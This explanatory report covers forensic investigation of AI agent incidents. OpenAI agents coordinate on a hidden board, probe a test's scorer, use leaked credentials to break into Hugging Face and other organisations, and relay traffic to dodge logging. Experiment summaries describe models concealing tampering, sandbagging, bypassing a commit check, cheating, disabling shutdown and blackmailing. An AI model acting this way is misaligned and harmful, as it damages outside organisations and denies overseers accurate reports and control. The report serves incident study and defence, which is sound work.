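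METR traced one such chain, in which agents tried to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The coordinator gave this job to several agents and told them to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets. After many failures, these agents recruited one called URI23816B, and at least half a dozen agents helped it prepare a script. When URI23816B submitted its task, the script sent part of the scorer's command back to the board.

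The coordinator made the assignment, but an agent called 49903 had proposed the idea on July 9, and several agents had tried it before interest faded. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) criticises methods that name a single main source for an action, because one action can combine several decisions with different origins. It recommends starting with a specific question, such as which policy an action was based on or where one of its inputs came from. An investigator would get different answers about URI23816B's script by asking who ordered it and whose idea it was.

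To estimate how far the coordinator's assignments spread, METR drew 30 transcripts at random and found that 9 of the agents had received work originating with the coordinator. That is 30%, but the sample is small. For a sample share $\hat p$ from $n$ agents, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

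With $\hat p = 0.3$ and $n = 30$, the interval runs from about 17% to 48%, or about 200 to 575 agents on a board of 1,200. The sample therefore supports the claim that the coordinator's work reached a substantial part of the board, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many agents that was. The interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for links that the AI analysts missed or invented.

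An agent that received an assignment also did not necessarily carry it out. The coordinator sent some assignments related to Hugging Face, but METR does not consider it one of the main coordinators of that attack. Other agents led the attack, including JAN183411, which had been the first to run a command on Hugging Face's servers.

### Traffic outside the main board

OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package store during the incident was on the main board. METR found this consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully. METR's own figure of "well over 95%" is instead the share of the board's activity for which it had the agents' transcripts. If both shares were exactly 95%, investigators would have the writers' transcripts for about 90% of the unsanctioned communication through the store ($0.95 \times 0.95 \approx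 0.90$).

Neither figure includes traffic that bypassed the store. Agents also shared files through an account on an outside storage service and through public datasets on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent read four results files from Hugging Face's servers that another agent's program had uploaded to a public dataset, without connecting to those servers itself.

METR's scans suggest that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place outside the main board. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned that board, so an agent that used only another channel would probably be missing from them. The scans are therefore better evidence of where the board's users communicated than of whether a separate group existed elsewhere.

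Different incidents can involve separate groups of agents. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on September 4, 2026, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public websites, mostly on an obscure German wiki, during a timed web-research task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts believe these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

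These researchers had no transcripts, so their findings show what can be learned from messages alone. They could recover many deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, though the wiki did not save its shortest edits. They could see what the agents asked for and which answers the agents shared. Their attribution to OpenAI relies heavily on the agents' own statements, which need to be treated with caution because the agents also impersonated the site's moderators. collusion.wiki acknowledges that the chain of thought would be much better evidence of what the agents wanted.

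### Contact and influence

Two agents on the main board may behave alike even if neither influenced the other. At 21:13 on July 9, an agent created a directory as a personal mailbox and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, 23619E created its own mailbox. Its reasoning shows it working out the idea from scratch because the main list of messages had become too long, and METR believes it invented the mailbox independently, although the sequence looks like imitation. About eight hours after that, another agent opened a newly created mailbox, decided in its reasoning to adopt "this new convention" and then copied it, which gave METR clear evidence of influence.

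An agent's reasoning can also show that a message stopped it from acting. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering. The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and appears to have dropped the idea. But it had already worried that the email might be improper, so it might have decided against it anyway.

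Even without an agent's reasoning, investigators can sometimes show that information passed between agents. If an agent uses a password that was available only in a message on the board, it must have got the password from that message, directly or through another agent. The Hugging Face user credentials posted on July 10 were publicly exposed, so an agent could have found them elsewhere, and investigators would also need the transcript to show the agent reading them on the board.

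METR tried to measure influence across the whole board by scoring messages. An AI classifier picked out the most important messages that each agent read and rated each message from 1 to 5 by how much the agent then changed its behaviour. METR squared the ratings, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. A small number of messages accounted for much of the total. At 16:00 on July 11, a majority of all messages concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of those rated highly important. The scores probably distinguish messages that agents acted on from background chatter, but each score depends on a judgement about what the agent would have done otherwise, which the transcript doesn't record.

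The timing of the attack suggests that the board as a whole had a large effect. On July 11 an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another posted a reproduction of the method. Within hours, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. It is unlikely that hundreds of agents on different tasks independently targeted the same company that morning.

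However, the same agents might have behaved badly even without the board. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that found the board were therefore mostly those with the strongest reason to look for a way to cheat. A simple comparison with agents that never found it would not separate the influence of the messages from the effect of an impossible task.

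Reruns could separate the two. Investigators would restart an agent just before it read a message, many times with the message in place and many times without it. For an action $a$, the message's influence is

$$P(a \mid \text{message present}) - P(a \mid \text{message removed}).$$

If an agent joined the attack in 60 of 100 runs with the message and 45 of 100 without it, the message's estimated influence would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 29. Even 200 runs would leave the influence of a single message quite uncertain.

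The result would also depend on which messages the investigators removed. On July 11, an agent that missed one message about Hugging Face would soon have found dozens of others, so deleting one might change nothing even if the board as a whole was decisive. To test the board's effect, investigators would have to remove groups of related messages, and finally the whole board. METR could not run such tests on the internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it might react differently from a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

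## Which outside systems were reached, and what harm followed?

Tracing messages shows investigators which agents knew what. They also have to identify which computers the agents got into, some of which may belong to people who had nothing to do with the experiment. If the coding agent that deleted the script held a password to the company's code repository, investigators have to check every machine the password opens, and then every machine those machines sent data to. The list grows quickly, though most of the machines on it will probably turn out to be unaffected.

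### Following data in time order

A provenance graph helps investigators narrow down which systems may have been affected. Each file, password, account or machine is a node, and each flow of information is an arrow labelled with its time. A system counts as possibly affected only if investigators can reach it from the agent by following arrows in chronological order.

Suppose agent A posts the password for a machine, H, on a message board, and agent B uses it. The logs contain five flows.

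| Time | Flow | Possibly affected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | H sends a report to machine S | A |
| 10:00 | A posts the password on the board | A, board |
| 10:05 | B reads the post | A, board, B |
| 10:10 | B logs in to H | A, board, B, H |
| 10:40 | H sends files to machine T | A, board, B, H, T |

T may be affected, because H sent it files after the login. S is not affected, because H sent it data at 09:30, before any agent had entered H. A map without times would show both machines as possibly affected, since H sent data to both.

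In symbols, a system $v_k$ is possibly affected by an agent $v_0$ if there is a path $v_0 \to v_1 \to \dots \to v_k$ whose flows happened at times

$$t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_k.$$

The right-hand column of the table shows how to find all such systems. Investigators sort the flows by time and start with a list containing only the agent. They then go through the flows in order, adding the receiver whenever the sender is already on the list. One pass through the log is enough, even if it holds millions of flows.

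The rule identifies only systems that may have been affected. The 10:40 transfer may have been a routine backup that B never touched, and investigators would have to open the files to find out. A path can also go unused for days, as happened with the key material in OpenAI's package store that other agents reused on July 19.

Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly, and times that investigators reconstruct from transcripts can be wrong by minutes. If the relative error between two times could be as large as $\delta$, the safe condition for neighbouring flows is $t_i \le t_{i+1} + \delta$. If H had sent its report to S at 10:08, two minutes before the login, a possible error of five minutes would put S back on the list.

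Investigators trace forward from the agent to find systems it may have altered, but they have to trace backward to find people whose data it may have seen. If a customer had stored a file on H at 09:00, B could have read it at 10:15, even though no path leads from the agent to the customer's own computer. OpenAI says its agents took dozens of other companies' API keys (passwords that programs use) from Hugging Face on July 12. Each theft exposed the key's owner, but the owner's systems belong on the list of possibly altered systems only if somebody used the key. The owner's login records from that day onward could show whether anyone did.

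### Too many suspects, or too few

The method flags too much when many systems share one service. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to the package store on April 20. Anything that downloaded a package from the store after that date is connected to an agent by a time-ordered path, so the method flags it, and the store's purpose was to supply packages to workloads. Researchers who work with provenance graphs call this dependency explosion.

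Dividing a system into smaller nodes narrows down what may have been affected. On July 9, an agent replaced a trusted container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run) in the store's cache with one it controlled. Treating the whole store as a single node makes every later download suspect, whereas giving each cached image its own node limits suspicion to the workloads that fetched that image after the swap. OpenAI confirmed that the swap had worked and found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the false image. This finding is only as reliable as the store's download records, and agents had administrator rights over the store for part of that week.

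Missing logs, by contrast, can make the list of affected systems too short. Some of the agents sent requests through a public website that takes screenshots of other pages, then read the reply from the picture. The destination server would have recorded a visit from the screenshot service, and OpenAI's network would have recorded a request to an unremarkable public tool. Unless investigators have the agent's transcript or the screenshot service's records, the graph has a gap there, and all the systems beyond it are missing from the list. Agents also passed data through temporary tunnels and text-sharing websites, which leave similar gaps.

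A system may be missing from the list of affected systems because complete logs show that no path leads to it, or because the logs that would record such a path don't exist. Investigators can clear the system in the first case, but in the second they can't tell whether it was reached. Companies tend to write "no evidence of access" in both cases, so readers need to know which records the company searched.

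The container that the agents took over at the cloud provider Modal is a good test because two companies investigated it using different records. OpenAI dates the first command that an agent ran there to 08:30 on July 9 and the first confirmed administrator-level ("root") access to 11:34. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face dates the first recovered root-level command on an outside sandbox to 04:01 that day.

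If both companies mean the same container, root access began more than seven hours before the time OpenAI lists as "first confirmed". Investigators relying on OpenAI's timeline would therefore rule out a system that exchanged data with the container at six in the morning, even though Hugging Face's timeline suggests it could have been affected. When deciding which systems to check, investigators should use the earliest time that any record supports and remember that the true time may be earlier still.

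### Identifiers, and where they stop working

Software engineers have a standard way to trace a request's path without reconstructing it by hand. A program attaches a random number, called a trace identifier, to the request. Every service that handles the request logs the number and passes it on. An engineer can then search all the logs for that number to find everything the request set off.

Inside one company this can work well, provided that the identifier is unique to each run. OpenAI had wanted something like it, and its report lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its network controls were meant to address. But the agents shared a login to the package store, so the login couldn't be used to tell them apart. OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new workloads when it rebuilt the store on July 5 and 6, and within days agents had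 obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Requests made with anonymous tokens are no easier to attribute than requests made with a shared login. To identify the agent, the sandbox would have had to add an identifier to each outgoing request, at a point the agent could not change.

Trace identifiers mostly stop working when a request passes from one organisation to another. Hugging Face has no reason to keep an identifier that OpenAI's software generated, and couldn't look it up if it did. A relay such as the screenshot service sends a new request without the original identifier. An agent that writes its own network requests can leave the identifier out.

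Alan Chan and his co-authors have proposed identifiers meant to work across this border. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as every aeroplane has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up details such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes tying an agent's identity to a person or company that is answerable for it. Both proposals address a familiar problem for investigators, who may not know whom to investigate.

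Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that on July 16 the company had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack but still did not know which model was behind them. If the agents' requests had carried an identifier naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack.

The requests probably wouldn't have carried an identifier, though. The agents got in with leaked credentials, so the logins pointed to innocent Hugging Face users, and much of the traffic came from a Modal customer's container. An identifier helps most when an agent has no reason to hide and its traffic takes the normal route, such as when a research agent visits a government website too often or reads a page it should have left alone. These cases are far more common than break-ins, and identifiers could save both sides a lot of searching. A missing identifier might become a warning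 sign, but only once most legitimate agents carry one.

### Six kinds of impact

A list of affected systems shows little about harm, because a server that answered a single request appears alongside one whose passwords were taken. To sort the entries, investigators can check which of these things an agent did to each system: contacted it, logged in or ran commands there, read data, changed data, kept a way back in, or used it to reach other systems.

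Each question needs its own evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the previous one. For example, an agent can overwrite a file it never read. Running a command on a machine gives an agent the chance to read and change things, but doesn't prove that it did either. The table applies the questions to the three outside parties that OpenAI describes in most detail. One of them holds an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

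| Question | Hugging Face | Modal customer's container | Account at Organization 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logged in or ran commands | Commands on 41 production workers, root on at least one production machine | Root inside the container | Logged in with a leaked credential |
| Read data | Four private code repositories, private datasets, many credentials | Not stated | Not stated |
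| Changed data | Altered one private code repository, created new workloads in connected clusters | Installed software | Uploaded files, added a label to an existing image repository |
| Kept access | Remote-control program on the workers | Used as a base from July 9 | Used from July 9 to 13 |
| Reached others | Used Hugging Face's signing material to download a user's private file | Launched the attack on Hugging Face | Staged files for attacks on OpenAI's package store |

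The workers in the table are programs on Hugging Face's servers that open datasets and prepare previews. Because they process files that strangers upload, they are an obvious place for an attack to start.

The number of affected systems depends heavily on what counts as affected. Around midnight on July 11, an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 clusters (groups of machines) connected to Hugging Face's access system. Listing a cluster does not show that it was breached. OpenAI describes agents creating new workloads in only two of the connected clusters, and some of the agents' attempts to see more failed because their credential did not allow it.

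The answer also depends on whom investigators count as the victim. Modal has said that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised "in any way", but the agents had full control of one customer's container. Both statements are true, and a graph with a single node for Modal could not represent both. The account at Organization 1 is a similar case. OpenAI found no evidence of an effect on Organization 1's own data or systems beyond the use of that account. But one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 agents added a label to the account's existing image repository, which was public. Only the platform's download records could show whether anyone downloaded an image that the agents had put there.

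### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face's first statement reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets, had checked its published software and found it clean, and was still working out whether the attack had affected customers. In late July, it published a much longer technical timeline. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the timeline gives times to the minute, quotes the attackers' commands, and shows that most of the activity took place on a single day.

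The security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox, matched them against its own platform's records, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. It concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the hacking tests. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

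OpenAI instead traced its agents' activity, and its account of what they took is longer. It includes four private code repositories, two private files of 16 and 731 megabytes connected with the CyberGym hacking test, and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code store and staff messaging system. The two accounts differ but do not clearly conflict. The code was Hugging Face's own, so it would not appear in a count of customer content, and the two files may well have come from the five datasets.

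OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the tampering also agree, although OpenAI's is more worrying. An agent altered one of the private code repositories and proposed a change, which triggered automatic checks. If the change had been released, the attack could have spread to Hugging Face's users. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted without any release, which is consistent with Hugging Face's finding that its published software was clean.

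The agents probably sought material related to their tests and left most customers' data alone, though some questions remain open. Two investigations with different evidence support this conclusion, and the datasets fit what the agents were trying to do.

Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions includes only those it could recover, and most of the detail comes from one outside sandbox. Agents that reached Hugging Face by other routes, such as the package store or the screenshot service, may be under-represented. Hugging Face decoded most of the agents' encrypted payloads, but the contents of the rest are unknown.

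More worrying, the agents passed data to each other by uploading stolen private files and production secrets to public Hugging Face datasets. They encrypted some of this material, including the 16-megabyte file. In at least one case, a GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI does not mention encryption. Anyone with an internet connection could have downloaded the public copies while they were up. Hugging Face's download logs could show whether outsiders did, but neither company's published findings settle this.

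The timeline also starts too late to include an incident in May. During what OpenAI describes as unrelated training work, agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet. They used the tokens to create a repository and run a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but the six users were affected either way, because their accounts had been used.

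Nobody has published an estimate of the cost. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside forensic specialists, report the attack to law enforcement and advise its users to replace their access tokens. Replacing tokens takes each user only minutes, but the advice applied to a great many people whose data no agent had touched.

### From four accounts to more than 100 organisations

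Agents reached other outside services besides Hugging Face, and OpenAI's count has grown. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. The agents had used one of the four accounts as a relay and another for storage, and had only read data in the remaining two. The company said it was notifying the services' owners.

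By September 26, two months later, OpenAI had sent notices to over 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI says a notice does not imply that an agent saw private information or compromised a system, and that most of the activity it has reviewed came from routine research tasks, including visits to public web pages. Some of these organisations may therefore belong only in the "contacted" row, but outsiders can't tell how many without a breakdown by type of impact.

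OpenAI has not finished its review. It is going through roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and has said the work could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The company still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found.

Outsiders found several of the other cases, including the agents' posts on the German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. A day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour. The visible harm was to the wiki, which agents had filled with messages. What other agents did with the information they found there is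 less clear.

Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that further searching had found 12 more websites, with activity both before and after the period in the original report. One researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had looked for API keys that people had accidentally made public, and had used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. One key came from an obscure page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The statistics are meant for the public, so the agents probably exposed no secrets. But they had used somebody else's key, and the FBI's logs would presumably show the requests as coming from its owner. Investigators who ask whether an agent "read data" should therefore also ask whether the data was private.

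The forensics firm Asymmetric Security has since listed 55 organisations whose data it says OpenAI's agents accessed between March and September. They include the US Department of Education, the UN's trade and development body, the International Energy Agency and MAX.gov, a site that holds US federal budget documents. The firm also reports that the agents got into some test environments and probed a wider set of sites, including that of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. It used only public traces, and the logs left by some of the agents' methods had been deleted or are closed to outsiders, so it says public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. OpenAI says it checks such outside reports against its own findings.

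Two lists of this kind could help answer how many affected organisations nobody has found yet. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. If one list has $n_1$ organisations, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

OpenAI's list has 100 organisations and Asymmetric's has 55. With an invented figure of 40 organisations on both lists, the estimated total would be about 138. The two lists together would contain 115 organisations, leaving about 23 still to find.

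The real number would probably be higher than this method suggests. The formula assumes that being on one list makes an organisation no more likely to be on the other. But conspicuous agent activity on a website is easier for everyone to find, and OpenAI follows up on outside reports. Both effects increase the overlap and lower the estimate. The two lists would also have to use the same definition of "affected", and at present they don't seem to. Still, a very small overlap would strongly suggest that both investigations were missing many affected organisations.

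### How long the victims waited

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with a system that uses AI to sort its security alerts. The company cut the agents off about 58 hours after they first obtained internal data. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' likely role on July 20, nine days after that first access. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI for a warning, the agents could have had another week inside its systems.

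Other developers have had similar cases. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations in wrongly configured tests going back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). One model also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

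That number shows how many systems the package ran commands on, but the owners can't tell from it whether the package read their files or whether their machines passed anything on. A public package also raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's package store, because anyone may install it. Investigators would have to start a separate trace from each of the 15 machines, beginning when the package first ran there, and would need the owners' help.

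Some owners may hear about an incident too late to help. An agent accessed a Medicare portal on June 18, and the Australian government received a report of it on September 10, 84 days later. A site that keeps its access logs for 60 days would by then have deleted the best evidence of whether the agent had seen anything private. If the agent had got in with an exposed password, anyone else who found the password could have used it throughout those 84 days. A developer that suspects its agent has entered someone else's system should ask the owner at once to preserve the logs and replace the credentials, even if it can't yet say what the agent did.

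## What do controlled changes to the situation reveal about the cause?

Logs and transcripts can show what an agent did and which systems it reached, but they usually fit more than one explanation of why it did so. To choose between the explanations, investigators can put the same model back into the same situation, change one thing about the situation, and run the task many times to see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers in model forensics call such a change an environment intervention.

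*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read transcripts, especially the chain of thought, to collect possible explanations. They then work out what each explanation predicts about a slightly different situation, create that situation, and check whether the prediction holds. Gaps in the chain of thought matter less here because investigators use it only to get ideas for experiments.

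The most useful changes are those where rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the engineer investigating the deleted script has three explanations: the agent took the script for leftover test code, deleted it to make the program faster, or deleted it to escape the security team's monitoring.

| Change before the rerun | If it mistook the script for test code | If it wanted speed | If it wanted less monitoring |
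|---|---|---|---|
| A label in the script names the security team | Deletions nearly stop | Deletions continue | Deletions continue |
| The script no longer slows anything down | Deletions continue | Deletions nearly stop | Deletions continue |
| The script causes the same delay but records nothing | Deletions continue | Deletions continue | Deletions nearly stop |

Real results are rarely this clear, because a model can have several reasons at once. The engineer also needs many reruns. If the agent deletes the script in 13% of runs, there is a 6% chance that 20 reruns will show no deletion ($0.87^{20} \approx 0.06$). To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13% to 5%, the engineer would need about 200 runs with the change and 200 without it.

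Investigators read transcripts first because the real explanation may be one they would not have guessed. In one experiment, researchers gave DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, an easy maths test and asked it to report anything suspicious. The files included a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of R1, admitting it had made the questions easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it kept returning to the idea that it was the same model as the writer of the note and should act consistently with it. Without the transcripts, investigators might have guessed that R1 objected to weapons.

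The researchers tested this by having a whistleblowing employee, rather than an earlier copy of R1, tamper with the test. The scenario still involved weapons, but R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4%. Other models' rates fell by at most half. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that the drop didn't happen because R1 trusted its own notes more than an employee's. To check that R1 understood the question, the researchers also ran a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 concealed this in only one of 86 runs.

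### A blocked commit

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a case in which researchers tried to find out both what a model wanted and whether it knew it was doing wrong. They gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, a small job on a software library. The job was to set up an automatic check for type errors (places where code mixes up kinds of data), add a marker file, and commit the change (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions and bypass the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

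The model's reasoning often described fixing the errors as "a lot of work". If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the shortcut rate fell smoothly. This fits effort avoidance, but it would also fit if the model doubted it could finish.

Another possibility was that the model sincerely believed it should leave the errors alone. Its reasoning partly supported this, since it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. To test this, the researchers described the situation in the third person and asked what ought to happen. A model that misunderstood the task should sometimes answer that the errors can stay. Kimi never did, so it could apparently identify the right answer when it had no work to avoid. It may still have reasoned its way to a different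 answer during the task, because models can judge their own conduct differently from the same conduct described in the third person.

The researchers then looked for signs that the model knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after using the workaround than after fixing every error. The researchers never saw this pattern, and concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

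That conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The model might have suspected a test, failed to see what the choice of review meant, or disliked the workaround's discovery but disliked hiding it even more. Let $q$ be the probability that the review test would expose a model that knew it was disobeying, and assume that an innocent model always passes. Passing the test then changes the odds of misalignment to

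$$\text{new odds} = (1-q) \times \text{old odds}.$$

If investigators start at a 20% chance of misalignment, a pass lowers it to about 2% when the test catches 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 17% when it catches 20% of them. Nobody knows what share of misaligned models ($q$) the review test catches. It may well be low, because a misaligned model won't necessarily try to hide what it does.

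Investigators can estimate $q$ by trying the test on a model they know is misaligned. The essay proposes a demanding version, with two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake. A good investigation should incriminate only the deliberate one. The researchers tried a rough form of this with a task in which an agent repays a friend. In the deliberate case, the agent had a hidden instruction to send money to an address one letter different from the friend's. For the innocent case, they let a model make the honest payment and then edited the transcript so that the wrong address appeared throughout. Both transcripts end with the same payment, and the investigator has to find out which agent knew it was sending money to the wrong address.

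### Several reasons at once

Unlike the blocked commit, many cases have no single dominant cause. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added an unrequested warning to the investors. It never added one when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

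They then removed or reversed possible reasons for disclosure one at a time. Changing the target of surveillance from people to vehicles removed most of the ethical content and cut disclosure from 65% to 35%. Reassurance that the business was lawful, or that investors would lose nothing, lowered it by only about ten points. Deleting a sentence that described the email as part of an automated workflow lowered it to 51%. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of the main factors together.

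The recipient's identity affected disclosure even more than the ethical content did. Kimi disclosed the same surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. The researchers concluded that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. If ethics alone drove disclosure, the rate could be low for landlords but should be high for regulators. Some of the drop may, however, reflect how unusual it is to email a funding pitch to a regulator.

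Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden initially lowered disclosure by six points, which was not statistically significant. The country seemed to matter more once the researchers had removed other reasons for disclosure, including a line saying that the company's investor materials described the client vaguely as "regional security services".

| What Kimi K2.5 read | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden | Difference |
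|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 65% | 59% | 6 points |
| Several strong reasons removed, line on misleading investors kept | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| The same, with that line removed too | 19% | 3% | 16 points |

This is an interaction effect: the influence of one factor depends on whether another is present. In the last two rows, its size is the difference between the two differences:

$$(18 - 13) - (19 - 3) = -11 \text{ points}.$$

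When the company was in Myanmar, removing the line on misleading investors barely changed the disclosure rate (18% against 19%). When it was in Sweden, removing the line cut disclosure from 13% to 3%. Kimi seems to have needed only one reason to disclose, either the Myanmar location or the line on investors, so removing just one had little effect. An investigator who changed the country only in the original documents, which included the line, would probably have ruled out location as a cause.

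Interactions take far more runs to measure than single effects, because the errors of four rates add up. If each rate came from 100 runs, a 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −24 to +2 points. That would be enough runs to establish the fall from 19% to 3%, but not to establish that the country matters more without the other line.

### Changes that do too little or too much

Changing people to vehicles in the funding email also left some ethical content behind. When the researchers made Kimi justify its edits, it cited ethical concerns in 84% of cases with the original documents and in 26% with the vehicles. Some of the remaining 35% disclosure may therefore still have been ethical. The edit probably also reduced legal and reputational concerns, since tracking vehicles is less risky in those respects than tracking a persecuted minority. Part of the 30-point fall may be due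 to that reduction. One edit can thus remove too little of the intended factor and too much of others, and the disclosure rate alone doesn't show which error is larger.

A change can appear to remove a suspected cause without fully removing it. In an experiment on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test whose documentation warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the user wanted it to fail, so the researchers added a sentence explaining that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. In many transcripts, its reasoning acknowledged the new sentence but concluded that the documentation took priority.

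The side effects of a controlled change can also hide part of a real effect. In a number-guessing test, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by opening the file that held the answer. To find out whether the formal setting put pressure on the model, the researchers presented the test as a casual game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made Kimi more likely to treat the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages looking for the file. The pressure of a formal test may therefore increase cheating by more than the measured 20 percentage points.

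Researchers found both problems by rereading the reasoning after each change. Another precaution is to plan a series of situations, each differing from the next by one feature. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this with a simulated office mailbox. In one version, the model starts with the relevant messages open and an added note. The next version drops the note, and the last leaves every message unopened, so the model has to find the facts itself. Comparing each version with the next separates the effect of the note from the effect of the search. The model can also take a harmless action instead, which serves as a control.

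### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

Several well-known examples of dangerous behaviour have looked less alarming after tests like these. In one, models working through maths problems disabled their shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which people readily took as a sign of self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* cites an investigation of this behaviour in Google's Gemini by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who suspected that the model could not tell whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

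In another case, models that faced deletion blackmailed the people responsible. The prompt had told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction therefore accounts for much of the blackmail, though nobody had told the model to threaten anyone. The 18% rate without the instruction is still high. These figures describe an older model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

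Refusals can mislead in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed three Claude models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage, but two of the models often refused certain safety tasks. A model that refuses to help limit future models might be trying to protect them. When Anthropic investigated similar refusals in a later model, it found that the model may have interpreted the requests as an attempt to trick it into misbehaving.

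Some of the benign explanations rest on weaker tests. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay interprets the copying as poor judgement. But the question also signals that somebody is watching for this kind of cheating, so a model that had cheated knowingly might stop too. A better test would warn the model that copied answers don't help with new problems, without hinting that anyone would check.

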